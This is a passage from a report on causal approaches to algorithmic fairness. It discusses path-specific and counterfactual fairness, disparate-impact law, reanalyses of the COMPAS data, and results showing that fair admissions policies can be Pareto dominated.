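The detail could still help people agree. If both sides object to the earlier employers' refusals and neither objects to a pay difference that results from childcare, they will agree on $5,000. In that case they had shared values all along but couldn't see it using the cruder model. If they disagree about childcare, one will say $5,000 and the other $14,000, so they will still be $9,000 apart.

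### How to remove an unfair effect

Suppose the firm trains an algorithm on its past salaries to decide what to offer new employees. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep unfair effects out of such predictions, but all of them require someone to decide first which routes are fair and which are unfair.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, classify variables, which is less work than classifying every route. A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". Many people regard department choice at Berkeley as one. A *proxy* is an effect of the attribute that we think should not influence the prediction, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. On the paper's sceptical view, every route from A to the prediction is a problem unless it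 passes through a resolving variable. On its benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

The choice between these views matters most for variables that nobody has labelled. If M is unlabelled in the pay example, the whole gap of 14 is unfair on the sceptical view. On the benevolent view none of it is unfair, because no route, not even the direct one, passes through a proxy.

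Kilbertus and colleagues remove a proxy's influence by cancelling it out. Suppose an applicant's score X on a verbal test rises by half a point for every point on P, a measure of how much English the applicant speaks at home. Even if the predictor leaves out P, X still reflects it. If the predictor uses X − 0.5P instead, an intervention that raises P by one point raises both X and 0.5P by half a point, so the difference stays the same. Any effect of ethnicity on X that does not go through P remains, as the benevolent view allows. For the sceptical view, they instead hold the resolving variables fixed and cancel any remaining influence of the protected attribute A.

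Nabi and Shpitser remove the unfair effect while fitting the model, by choosing the model that fits the data best among those whose estimated unfair effect lies within a narrow range. They tried this on the COMPAS data, treating the direct route from race to predicted reoffending as unfair and the route through prior convictions as fair, an assumption they made "for illustration". Without the constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to black along the direct route multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. When they required this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model lowered accuracy to 64.0%. They also built an approximation of COMPAS, found a ratio of 2.1, and concluded that the tool was probably "severely discriminatory". Someone who thinks that heavier policing produced many of the prior convictions would not regard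 the constrained model as fair, because it keeps the effect through convictions.

Chiappa and Gillam object that such constraints distort the model of how the data arose. The pay example shows how this can happen. With a linear model and a direct effect constrained to zero, Nabi and Shpitser's method amounts to leaving A out of the regression. Suppose half of the employees are men and the noise has variance 4. A regression of salary on M alone then gives a year of experience a coefficient of 3.25 rather than 3, because experience partly stands in for being a man. The average gap in predicted pay is 13, although the fair route accounts for only 12, so half of the direct effect still enters the predictions through M.

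Another problem is that when M lies on an unfair route, Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over the values M could take, so a man with six years of experience and a man with twelve get the same prediction. Chiappa and Gillam instead remove only the unfair effect from each person's M. They use abduction, as in counterfactual fairness, but reset A only on the unfair links. For a man with nine years of experience, the noise is 9 − 4 = 5. With women as the baseline, his corrected experience is five years and his predicted salary is 3 × 5 = 15. If only the direct route is unfair, his experience stays at nine years and his predicted salary is 3 × 9 = 27.

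The choice of baseline also matters if the predictions set people's pay, since using men as the baseline would raise women's salaries instead of lowering men's. Loftus and colleagues add that it is unclear in what sense the corrected prediction is the most accurate fair one. They prefer to infer the fair part of each variable and train a new predictor on it.

### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

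These methods are about effects of the protected attribute, but decisions can also differ between groups because something else influences both the attribute and the decision. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, give the example of a company that hires only people with higher education, where education also makes people less religious. If 60% of non-believing applicants and 40% of believing applicants have higher education, the company will hire non-believers at a rate 20 percentage points higher, even though changing an applicant's religion would not change the decision. Zhang and Bareinboim call this kind of difference *spurious*.

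Their formula splits the whole gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group into three parts. It is easiest to follow as a series of steps from the advantaged group's actual rate to the disadvantaged group's actual rate:

1. Replace the advantaged group with the members of the disadvantaged group, imagining that they had belonged to the advantaged group. The change in the rate is the spurious part.
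2. Let the mediators take the values they actually have for these people, while the decision-maker still treats them as members of the advantaged group. This change is the indirect part.
3. Let the decision-maker treat them as members of the disadvantaged group. This change is the direct part.

The three changes add up to the gap because each step begins where the previous one ended. In the pay example, nothing influences both sex and salary, so the spurious part is zero and the gap is 12 + 2.

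In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, a gap of 35.2 percentage points consisted of 23.1 points from spurious effects, 7.5 from direct effects and 4.6 from indirect effects. An organisation that removed only the direct discrimination would still have a gap of 27.7 points. In another simulation, direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each cancelled out, leaving a gap of less than one point, so a check for statistical parity alone would have missed them.

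People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether a spurious difference is unfair. Zhang and Bareinboim treat it as a possible form of discrimination and cite redlining, in which banks refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods and so exclude many people from minorities. Loftus and colleagues count a decision as unfair to a group only if membership of the group causes it. If a spurious difference still seems unfair, they say, we should treat the common cause behind it as another protected attribute. In the hiring example, that would mean protecting applicants from discrimination based on education, which few employers would accept.

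### Where the classification comes from

In most of the research, the analyst decides. Kilbertus and colleagues say openly that a proxy is an effect of the protected attribute "that we choose to label as a proxy". Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of which causal paths are unfair a "domain specific issue" and regard human intuition as the "gold standard" for judging whether a method is fair. Stating these choices openly lets critics see which label to dispute, but doesn't give them a reason to accept it.

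In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu argues that the central moral task of the path-specific approach is to sort the routes by which race or sex affects a decision into fair and unfair, and that causal reasoning offers little help with it. On her account, we conclude that we sorted the routes correctly if the resulting decisions match our moral judgements, and sort them again if they don't, so she asks what the causal analysis has contributed.

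She seems right about where the moral judgements come from, but she underrates what the analysis can do. A person may feel sure that paying more for experience is fair and also that a $14,000 pay gap is outrageous. The equations show that if paying more for experience is fair, only $2,000 of the gap is unfair, so the person has to give up one of the two judgements or explain how they fit together.

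Analysts could also use public opinion to decide which effects are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser appeal to a consensus that employers should not penalise women for having children. Loftus and colleagues cite studies in which most participants favoured redistribution, with their support depending on how much control people had over their outcomes. This suggests that a causal route is fair to the extent that people control what happens along it. The rule handles clear cases well, since nobody chooses their race. It is less helpful in the Berkeley admissions case, where women chose their departments but were influenced by things they had not chosen. Surveys also find that people disagree about which features a fair decision may use, so an analyst who follows the majority is still taking a side.

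The law offers more than either of these, and the best case that somebody has already fixed the routes rests on it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, build their method on two doctrines that courts apply in the United States and the European Union:

- *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Plaintiffs have to show that the attribute had a causal connection to the decision, as Makhlouf and colleagues note, and Plečko and Bareinboim link the doctrine to the direct route.
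- *Disparate impact* is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, such as a test that everybody has to take. It concerns the indirect and spurious routes. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

On this approach, the business necessity set consists of the routes that pass the necessity test, and the analyst takes these routes from the law instead of choosing them. Wu and colleagues similarly define indirect discrimination through attributes whose use "cannot be legally justified".

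American employment law shows how much such a test can settle. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because these requirements excluded black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination in employment. Even if a practice is related to the job, workers can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

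Whether a requirement predicts performance is largely a factual question. An agency can check whether stronger applicants make better construction workers, and if strength doesn't matter, almost nobody will defend a strength test. Most people also agree that a committee should not reject a woman because she is a woman. When the parties to a dispute share such a standard, better evidence can dissolve their conflict.

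The law leaves more room for disagreement when a practice has a small benefit and excludes many people. Suppose a strength test raises a firm's output by 1% and excludes half the women who apply. A perfect causal model would give both numbers, but judges would still have to decide whether the benefit makes the test necessary.

Lawyers also disagree about the direct route. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 opinion that computer scientists often quote, a federal appeals court wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". Nabi and Shpitser read this as a description of the natural direct effect. But the opinion carries little weight as precedent, and Hu points out in the first part of an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) that lawyers dispute whether discrimination is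 a direct effect at all.

The law can also change without a change in the facts. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to start repealing regulations based on the doctrine. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact rules.

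An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 remains in force in 2026. Workers can still sue their employers under it, and some states enforce similar laws. Whether a route counts as unfair can therefore depend on who brings the case. In the pay example, a federal agency that follows the order would pursue only the direct effect of 2. A private plaintiff could also challenge how the firm rewards uninterrupted experience, which would put up to 14 in dispute.

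The order's defenders argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Its critics reply that without such liability, employers have little reason to drop requirements that exclude people needlessly. Research on how employers respond to this liability could settle part of the dispute, but not whether an employer who treats applicants identically must also answer for disadvantages that arose before they applied, the question that divided people over Berkeley.

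## Do causal definitions remove the conflict between fairness criteria?

The impossibility theorems hold wherever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, even if it has been settled which effects of race and sex are unfair. Some researchers argue, without disputing the theorems, that causal reasoning removes the conflict. They propose to predict a different outcome, to compare imagined worlds rather than groups, to apply different criteria to different causal routes, or to choose the criterion according to how the data arose.

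### Predicting an outcome that the protected attribute did not cause

If a protected attribute A causes an outcome Y, Kusner and colleagues would replace Y with the closest quantity that A does not cause. They assume that A and Y have no common cause, so the two are associated only if A causes Y. The new target is therefore independent of A and has the same base rate in every group. Equal base rates are an exception to the theorems, which is why Kusner and colleagues call the incompatibility "irrelevant".

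One of their examples is a lender whose applicants may default because prejudiced employers will not hire them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group are qualified for work. Every qualified man finds a job, but prejudiced employers turn away 40% of the qualified women. People with jobs repay and people without jobs default, so 50% of the men and 30% of the women would repay. Qualifications have a base rate of 50% in both groups. If the lender approves 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex, it approves 500 men and 500 women, with these results:

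| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| *Judged against qualifications* | | |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified applicants approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants approved | 20% | 20% |
| *Judged against repayment* | | |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 48% |
| Share of repayers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 20% | 37% |

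The lender satisfies all the criteria at once when its decisions are judged against qualifications. Equal base rates make this possible but do not guarantee it, because the error rates would differ again if the lender were worse at recognising qualified women than qualified men. But against repayment, the lender satisfies neither predictive parity nor equalized odds, and it loses money on more than half of its loans to women.

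The argument therefore depends on the premise that we should stop predicting Y whenever A causes it. This premise is easy to accept when Y is a bad measure of what people care about, and in those cases better facts can remove the conflict. Arrests, for example, are a bad measure in a county where the police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily.

But Kusner and colleagues apply the premise to loans too, even if default is "the objectively ideal measure" for the lender's decision. The bank and its critics could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the bank should make these loans. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that banks may find it unfair to have to lend at rates that do not match the chances of success, but reply that such loans could help more women's businesses succeed and gradually weaken the prejudice. Evidence could test that prediction, but somebody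 has to bear the losses in the meantime.

Silva raises the same problem from the applicant's side. If customers will avoid a business because of its owner's ethnic background, a loan may leave the owner in debt. Silva asks whether the lender is doing the applicant a favor "given that the risk is real". He thinks lenders could still use the actual risk to screen out extreme cases. He also suggests spreading the burden of failure through government or charity funds, or through tax incentives for banks. These suggestions seem sensible, but the conflict is now over who should pay for the effects of discrimination rather than over error rates.

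### Is counterfactual fairness just statistical parity?

In the loan example, a rule based on qualifications approved equal numbers of men and women. Rosenblatt and Witter argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that this is no coincidence. If they are right, Kusner and colleagues have taken one side of the conflict rather than found a way around it.

Rosenblatt and Witter offer theorems that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity and, with a small change to the predictor, the reverse. For the first, they note that a counterfactually fair predictor relies on background factors U that are independent of the protected attribute A, so U and the predictions have the same distribution in every group. For the second, they take any predictor that satisfies statistical parity and declare its output to be U. This "U" is independent of A, as required, and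 a new predictor that repeats it does not change when A changes. They conclude that a trivial modification makes any predictor with statistical parity counterfactually fair.

They also compared three algorithms from the counterfactual fairness literature with simpler methods on law-school data and two other datasets. One of the simple methods rescales scores so that every group has the same average and spread. They report that two simple methods did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. However, one of the three algorithms was only a model with the protected attribute deleted. They used it in place of Level 1 of Kusner and colleagues' scheme because data rarely include features that the protected attribute does not affect.

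Silva replied that the converse theorem is false, because calling a predictor's output a background factor does not make it one. His counterexample is a predictor that reports how many standard deviations a person's test score lies above or below their own group's average. This satisfies statistical parity if scores follow a bell curve in each group. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores that people would get as members of one group and as members of the other. If ρ = 1, a person who scores two standard deviations above their group's average would have done the same in the other group, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, people with that score would, on average, have been only one standard deviation above the other group's average, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Nobody ever sees both scores for the same person,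 so ρ cannot be determined from data.

Silva concludes that statistical parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions. Rosenblatt and Witter had acknowledged that the implication can fail once someone specifies a causal model, but said they were considering a case where they could build "a causal model of our choice". Silva's position seems stronger, because counterfactual fairness is a claim about what would have happened to actual people, and choosing a model to suit the predictor doesn't make that claim true.

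The other theorem matters more here, and it holds in simple cases, as Silva agrees. It can fail when a predictor uses a feature that is associated with A but not caused by it. For example, race does not cause age, so a counterfactually fair risk score may use age. If defendants of one race are younger on average, the score may flag them more often. The theorem can also fail when a person's record does not determine U exactly, because estimates of U may be more spread out in one group than in another.

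Without such complications, counterfactual fairness requires statistical parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of the Berkeley case in which no unrecorded factor influences more than one of sex, department choice and admission. In that model, an overall gap like Berkeley's violates counterfactual fairness even if every department treats the sexes alike. Adopting counterfactual fairness in such a case means adopting statistical parity, and so giving up predictive parity for the original outcome.

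### Comparing the same people in two imagined worlds

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, keep the original outcome and change the criteria. They imagine one world in which a decision-maker, such as a recruiter or a police officer, perceives everybody as a member of group 0, and another in which the decision-maker perceives everybody as a member of group 1. A person has the outcome Y(0) and the prediction Ŷ(0) in one world, and Y(1) and Ŷ(1) in the other. Each statistical criterion then has a causal version:

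- *Causal parity:* E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0, so the outcome is equally common in both worlds.
- *Causal equalized odds:* P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | Y(0) = y) = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | Y(1) = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, so the true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in both worlds.
- *Causal positive predictive parity:* P(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ(0) = 1) = P(Y(1) = 1 | Ŷ(1) = 1), so a positive prediction is equally reliable in both worlds.

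Their Theorem 1 states that if causal parity holds, some classifier satisfies both causal equalized odds and causal positive predictive parity. They conclude that there is "no fundamental disagreement" between fairness criteria once we define them causally.

The proof applies the identity from Chouldechova's impossibility result once to each world. The base rates in the identity are now P(Y(0) = 1) and P(Y(1) = 1), and causal parity is the assumption that these are equal, meaning that the decision-maker does not discriminate on average. The theorem guarantees that the causal criteria are compatible only under this assumption. If employers would hire 50% of applicants when they perceive them all as men and 20% when they perceive them all as women, the causal criteria conflict just as the statistical criteria do for groups with those base rates.

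It also guarantees only that some classifier exists, which could be one that gives everybody a positive prediction. To get a useful classifier, Rahmattalabi and Xiang rely on a stronger condition, *conditional causal parity*. This requires the outcome to be equally common in both worlds among people who had the same features before the decision-maker perceived their race or sex. A classifier that uses only those earlier features then meets all the causal criteria.

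Causal parity is still easier to satisfy than equal base rates in the actual groups. Both imagined worlds contain the same people, so existing differences between men and women, or between black and white defendants, do not affect the comparison. This resolves the puzzle about Berkeley, because with the same applicants in both worlds, if an applicant's perceived sex makes no difference in any department, it makes no difference overall.

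The same feature means that the causal criteria leave out much of what people care about. If a risk score uses only age and past convictions, in a county where a defendant's perceived race has no effect on whether the police arrest them again, the score satisfies every causal criterion, whatever its error rates in the actual groups. Its false-positive rates could differ between those groups as much as those of COMPAS did, and ProPublica's complaint was about that difference among actual defendants.

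Rahmattalabi and Xiang's own results show how far the two kinds of criteria can come apart. They simulated 100,000 job applicants among whom men and women were equally qualified, but interviewers and the employer favored men. They also used records of traffic stops in New Orleans, where the task was to predict arrests. Their method estimates how each person would have fared if perceived as a member of one baseline group, and trains a classifier on those estimates. This removes the causal gaps completely, by design. The statistical gaps between the actual groups remain:

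| Gap between groups, in percentage points | Simulated hiring | Traffic stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive predictions | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Positive predictive value | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| True-positive rate | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| False-positive rate | 6.9 | 1.1 |

On the traffic stops, these gaps are smaller than those of the three standard methods Rahmattalabi and Xiang tried. But in the hiring simulation, the gap in positive predictive value is the largest of any method compared. They reply that the statistical measures rely on observed outcomes that are themselves unfair. That is a good answer for the simulation, where they created the discrimination themselves, but people would argue about how far discrimination explains the arrests in New Orleans.

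This approach narrows the conflict by isolating a question that evidence can in principle answer, which is whether a particular decision-maker would have acted differently had they perceived somebody's race or sex differently. It leaves open what the decision-maker owes to people whom others have already treated unfairly. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that an employer who hires on educational achievement may perpetuate past discrimination in schools, but is not liable for it if the job really requires the education. Anyone who thinks the employer should be held responsible can still object.

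### Different criteria for different causal routes

Plečko and Bareinboim deal with the conflict between statistical and predictive parity. Earlier path-specific methods remove the effect of the protected attribute along unfair routes, but do not specify how large the effect along fair routes should be. Plečko and Bareinboim fill this gap with a rule that has two parts:

- Along a route outside the business necessity set, the effect of A on the prediction must be zero.
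- Along a route inside the set, the effect of A on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome.

In the invented firm from the previous section, being a man adds 2 to a salary directly and 12 through experience. If the set contains only the route through experience, the effect on predicted salary must be 0 directly and 12 through experience. The regression on experience alone fails this test because its effect through experience is 13.

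If the set is empty, the effects along all routes are zero, so the average prediction is the same in both groups, which is statistical parity for yes-or-no predictions. If the set contains every route, the most accurate predictor passes the test. It gives each person the true chance of the outcome given everything on record, including A, so a prediction of 0.3 means a 30% chance in either group, as predictive parity requires. Other sets give criteria between these two, and Plečko and Bareinboim say practitioners therefore no longer face a "false dichotomy".

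They also derive a formula that shows why predictive parity belongs at this end of the range. Suppose the firm's most accurate predictor predicts a salary of 30 for some men and some women. The men would have earned 14 less had they been women. For the prediction to be equally accurate for both sexes, the women who receive it must make up those 14 in other ways, such as having worked longer than most women. A predictor can match people in this way only if it reproduces the whole effect of sex on pay, whereas statistical parity requires it to reproduce none of that effect.

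Satisfying the rule doesn't guarantee predictive parity, because the rule constrains only average effects. Adding random noise to the best predictor leaves the average effects unchanged, so the noisy predictor still satisfies the rule when every route is in the set. But among people with the same noisy prediction, members of the group with the higher average will tend to do better, so predictive parity fails.

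No predictor on the range satisfies both statistical parity and predictive parity when the outcome depends on A. Plečko and Bareinboim's remark that the criteria are "not really mutually exclusive" makes more sense as a claim about people's reasons, because they state this theorem themselves. Somebody may favor statistical parity because sex should not affect pay directly, and predictive parity because pay should reflect experience. The rule lets this person insist on zero effect through the direct route and accuracy for the route through experience, which resolves their internal conflict. It does not bring two people who disagree about experience any closer, since one will put that route in the set and the other will not. Where neither the law nor a consensus fixes the set, the conflict is now over what to include in it.

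### What the rule implies for COMPAS

Plečko and Bareinboim applied their rule to the Broward County data, comparing white with non-white defendants. In their model, race may affect a defendant's juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the current charge, and all of these may affect reoffending. Age and sex are associated with race but not caused by it, so differences that arise through them are spurious. The researchers imagined a court that allowed differences between the groups due to age and sex, but not those due to the direct or indirect effects of race, and built an adjusted predictor that follows this ruling.

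The table shows how much each kind of difference raises the rate for non-white defendants, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect, through offenses and charge | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |

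Under the imagined ruling, Northpointe's predictions fail on the direct and indirect effects, and the adjusted predictions pass.

In the direct effect row, the verdict hardly depends on the court's ruling. The effect on the prediction should be zero if the court forbids the direct route, and should match the effect on actual reoffending, which is also about zero, if the court allows it. Northpointe's predictions show an effect of 6 points, so they fail either way. People who disagree about the business necessity set could all accept this criticism if they accept the causal model, but they might not accept the model. "Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through the recorded offenses or the charge, so an effect through something the model omits, such as unemployment, would count as direct.

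Whether the adjusted predictions get the indirect effect right depends on whether the route through prior offenses is fair. They show almost no indirect effect, which is correct if the route is unfair, but if it is fair, the effect should be about 5 points. The table doesn't help a court decide whether the route is fair, and Plečko and Bareinboim describe their choice of the set as "arbitrary". The outcome also comes from arrest records, so if the route is allowed and the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, a predictor that matches the "actual" effect will reproduce the results of that policing.

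Plečko and Bareinboim then varied the business necessity set. They always excluded the direct effect, and allowed the indirect effect, the spurious effect, both or neither. The predictions came closest to statistical parity and were furthest from predictive parity when neither was allowed. The reverse was true when both were allowed, and the predictions were also more accurate. Allowing only the spurious effect made little difference. The trade-off between the criteria therefore remains, and the business necessity set determines where a predictor lies on it.

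In a second dataset, on the earnings of American government employees, the direct effect does depend on the ruling. An ordinary predictor directly favors men, as actual pay does. Plečko and Bareinboim count this as disparate treatment because they leave the direct route out of the set. Few people would object to that choice, and where everybody agrees on it, the analysis can settle whether the predictor is unfair.

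### Choosing the criterion by how the data arose

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) treats the statistical criteria as observable signs of counterfactual fairness. The paper describes three contexts that differ in why the protected attribute is associated with the outcome in the data, and the sign to look for depends on the context.

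In the measurement error context, the recorded outcome depends on A but the true outcome does not. For example, race might affect whether the police detect and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only the part of the record that race does not affect. That part is independent of race here, so counterfactual fairness corresponds to statistical parity.

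*Selection on the outcome.* Whether a person appears in the data depends on both A and Y. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rich people and 200 of 1,000 poor people have a disease. A hospital has lab results for everybody except half of the healthy poor people, who never came in for a test. The disease rate in its data is then 20% for rich patients and 33% for poor ones. A predictor that flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in each group satisfies equalized odds. It flags 24% of the rich patients and 33% of the poor ones, and its flags are correct 67% of the time for rich patients and 80% of the time for poor ones. Here counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds, and an auditor who checked for either of the other criteria would wrongly call the predictor unfair.

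In *selection on the predictors*, whether a person appears in the data depends on the protected attribute A and on features that affect the outcome. For example, a bank might attract mainly prosperous customers from one group and customers of all incomes from another. If people with the same finances are equally likely to repay regardless of group, a given score based on finances implies the same chance of repayment in both groups, even though one group has higher scores on average. In this case, counterfactual fairness corresponds to calibration.

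To illustrate this, Anthis and Veitch took a public dataset on incomes, invented a protected attribute with two equally large groups, and introduced each kind of bias in turn. They then trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each biased dataset. These are the sizes of the gaps between the groups, in percentage points:

| | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
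| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each context, the predictor meets one criterion almost exactly and misses the other two. The criteria are still incompatible, but someone who wants counterfactual fairness and knows the context has a reason to ignore the two that the predictor misses.

Anthis and Veitch also argue that a fair predictor may be no less accurate than an ordinary one on data without the bias, which is where accuracy matters. With measurement error, the fair predictor was right 77.0% of the time on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for the ordinary predictor. On data without the bias, it was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.3%. With selection on the outcome, the fair predictor was 1.6 points less accurate on the biased data and 1 point more accurate on data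 without the bias. With selection on the predictors, the two were about equally accurate on both kinds of data.

Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to dissolving a conflict, because how people came to be in a dataset is a factual question. Suppose two auditors are both looking for evidence that a patient's wealth changes a hospital's predictions, but one wants to test for statistical parity and the other for equalized odds. Learning how the hospital collected its data would settle their disagreement about which test to use.

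But the argument needs several assumptions, including that causal effects do not cancel each other out exactly. Anthis and Veitch suggest that practitioners could achieve counterfactual fairness with existing tools for enforcing statistical criteria, but those tools may work by producing this kind of cancellation. Silva's counterexample shows that a predictor can achieve statistical parity through cancellation without being counterfactually fair. Real data may also have more than one kind of bias. If the police detect crimes unevenly and the courts also release some defendants and not others, counterfactual fairness might not correspond to any of the three criteria.

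The most important assumption is that the association between A and Y is *purely spurious*: once we know a person's group, only the part of their record that A does not affect helps to predict Y. This rules out the county from the beginning of this report, in which employers turn black applicants away and people without work reoffend more. There, race affects employment, and employment helps to predict reoffending even among people of the same race. Anthis and Veitch hope that future work can go beyond purely spurious associations, but their result does not yet cover cases in which discrimination has changed a person's actual risk. Those are the cases in which the bank and the applicant, or the judge and the defendant, disagree even when they accept the same facts.

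## Can a causally fair rule leave everyone worse off?

Causal definitions of fairness can also conflict with the outcomes people want. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel, argues that a college using such a definition will typically admit a class that every member of its admissions committee likes less than another class it could have admitted.

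The paper sorts causal definitions into two families. One limits the effect of the protected attribute on decisions, and includes counterfactual and path-specific fairness. The other limits the effect of decisions on disparities between groups. It starts from the fact that a decision can change the outcome, since a rejected applicant may never get a degree, or may get one elsewhere. Write Y(1) for whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and Y(0) for whether they would graduate if rejected. (The number now stands for the decision, not for a perceived race or sex.) Three definitions use these quantities:

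- *Counterfactual predictive parity:* among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in every group.
- *Counterfactual equalized odds:* among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the admission rate is the same in every group, and likewise among applicants who would not.
- *Principal fairness:* among applicants with the same Y(0) and the same Y(1), the admission rate is the same in every group. A conditional version compares only applicants who are also alike in certain recorded features.

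### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with room for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target group that has had fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect an applicant's preparation, opportunities and preparation both affect the test score, and preparation affects the chance of graduating. The committee sees only race and test score.

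Committee members want graduates and diversity, but weigh them differently. Each member values admitting an applicant at the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ if the applicant belongs to the target group. A member with λ = 0 cares only about graduates, while a member with λ = 1/4 would choose an applicant from the target group over one from outside it whose chance of graduating is less than 25 percentage points higher.

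A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another policy that every committee member prefers, whatever their λ. "Everyone" here therefore means everyone on the committee. Some applicants may do better under the dominated policy.

For each of the five definitions, the researchers computed the fair policy that a member with λ = 1/4 would most prefer. All five policies were strongly dominated. Counterfactual and path-specific fairness did worst because they allowed only lotteries that gave every applicant the same chance.

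Under the paper's equations, the lottery would admit about 16,700 students from the target group, and about 31,000 of the 50,000 students admitted would graduate. Admitting the top-scoring half of each group would bring in just as many students from the target group and produce roughly 39,000 graduates. If the college then lowered the target group's cut-off slightly and raised the other group's, it could admit more students from the target group than the lottery would and still produce more graduates.

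### Why fair policies are usually dominated

A policy that no other policy dominates must have a cut-off for each group and admit everyone above it. Otherwise the college could replace an admitted applicant with a more promising one from the same group, and every member would approve. With two groups, the college can choose only one cut-off freely, because the number of places then determines the other.

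Counterfactual equalized odds requires both groups to have the same admission rate among would-be graduates and the same rate among would-be non-graduates. The college can adjust its cut-offs to meet the first condition, but the second will then be met only by coincidence. Ordinary equalized odds has the same problem, so it is not specific to causal definitions.

By Theorem 1, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. If there are finitely many kinds of applicant, a distribution is a list of probabilities, and "almost every" means that a list drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception. The paper extends this idea to infinitely many kinds. But real distributions aren't drawn at random, and the models that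 researchers choose for convenience may well be exceptions.

The theorem covers any set of decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and who rank applicants within each group in the same order. They may disagree about how much to favor one group over another. The theorem does not cover a committee whose members disagree about merit, for example when some value test scores and others value hardship.

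The same researchers and Sam Corbett-Davies developed the argument further in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023). Statistical parity and counterfactual predictive parity each impose only one condition, so an undominated policy can sometimes meet them. But in a standard model of admissions where the target group has a lower average graduation rate, no undominated policy meets counterfactual predictive parity. The proof of the general theorem does not cover counterfactual fairness, which compares people with identical records. For that case, the paper uses a separate theorem, which explains the lottery.

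### How fairness can force a lottery

The argument is easiest to follow for counterfactual fairness, where a hypothetical change in an applicant's race takes effect along every causal path and the committee sees both the new race and the new score.

1. Find the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Suppose this is somebody in the target group with a chance of 80%.
2. Consider what score this person would have had in the other group. The record does not settle this, so there are many possible counterparts, some more likely than others. Fairness requires that their average chance of admission, weighted by how likely each counterpart is, also be 80%.
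3. No counterpart can have a chance above 80%, because that is the highest chance anybody has. The average can then be 80% only if every counterpart has a chance of exactly 80%. If every score is possible for a counterpart, everybody in the other group has a chance of 80%.
4. Take any other applicant in the target group. All of this person's counterparts are in the other group, where everybody has a chance of 80%, so this person must have the same chance.

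Everybody therefore has the same chance of admission, and since the college has room for half of the applicants, that chance can be at most 50%. The proof for path-specific fairness takes the same steps. (If the committee instead went on treating applicants as members of their actual group, the argument would give a common chance within each group, and the two groups' chances could differ.)

If the college also considers a feature that race does not affect, such as age, it can select among applicants, but only by that feature. It could favor older applicants over younger ones, but not applicants with high scores over those with low scores.

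### The assumption that decides the result

Step 3 needs applicants with the same record to have many possible counterparts. In the simulation this comes from a single term in the equation for the test score:

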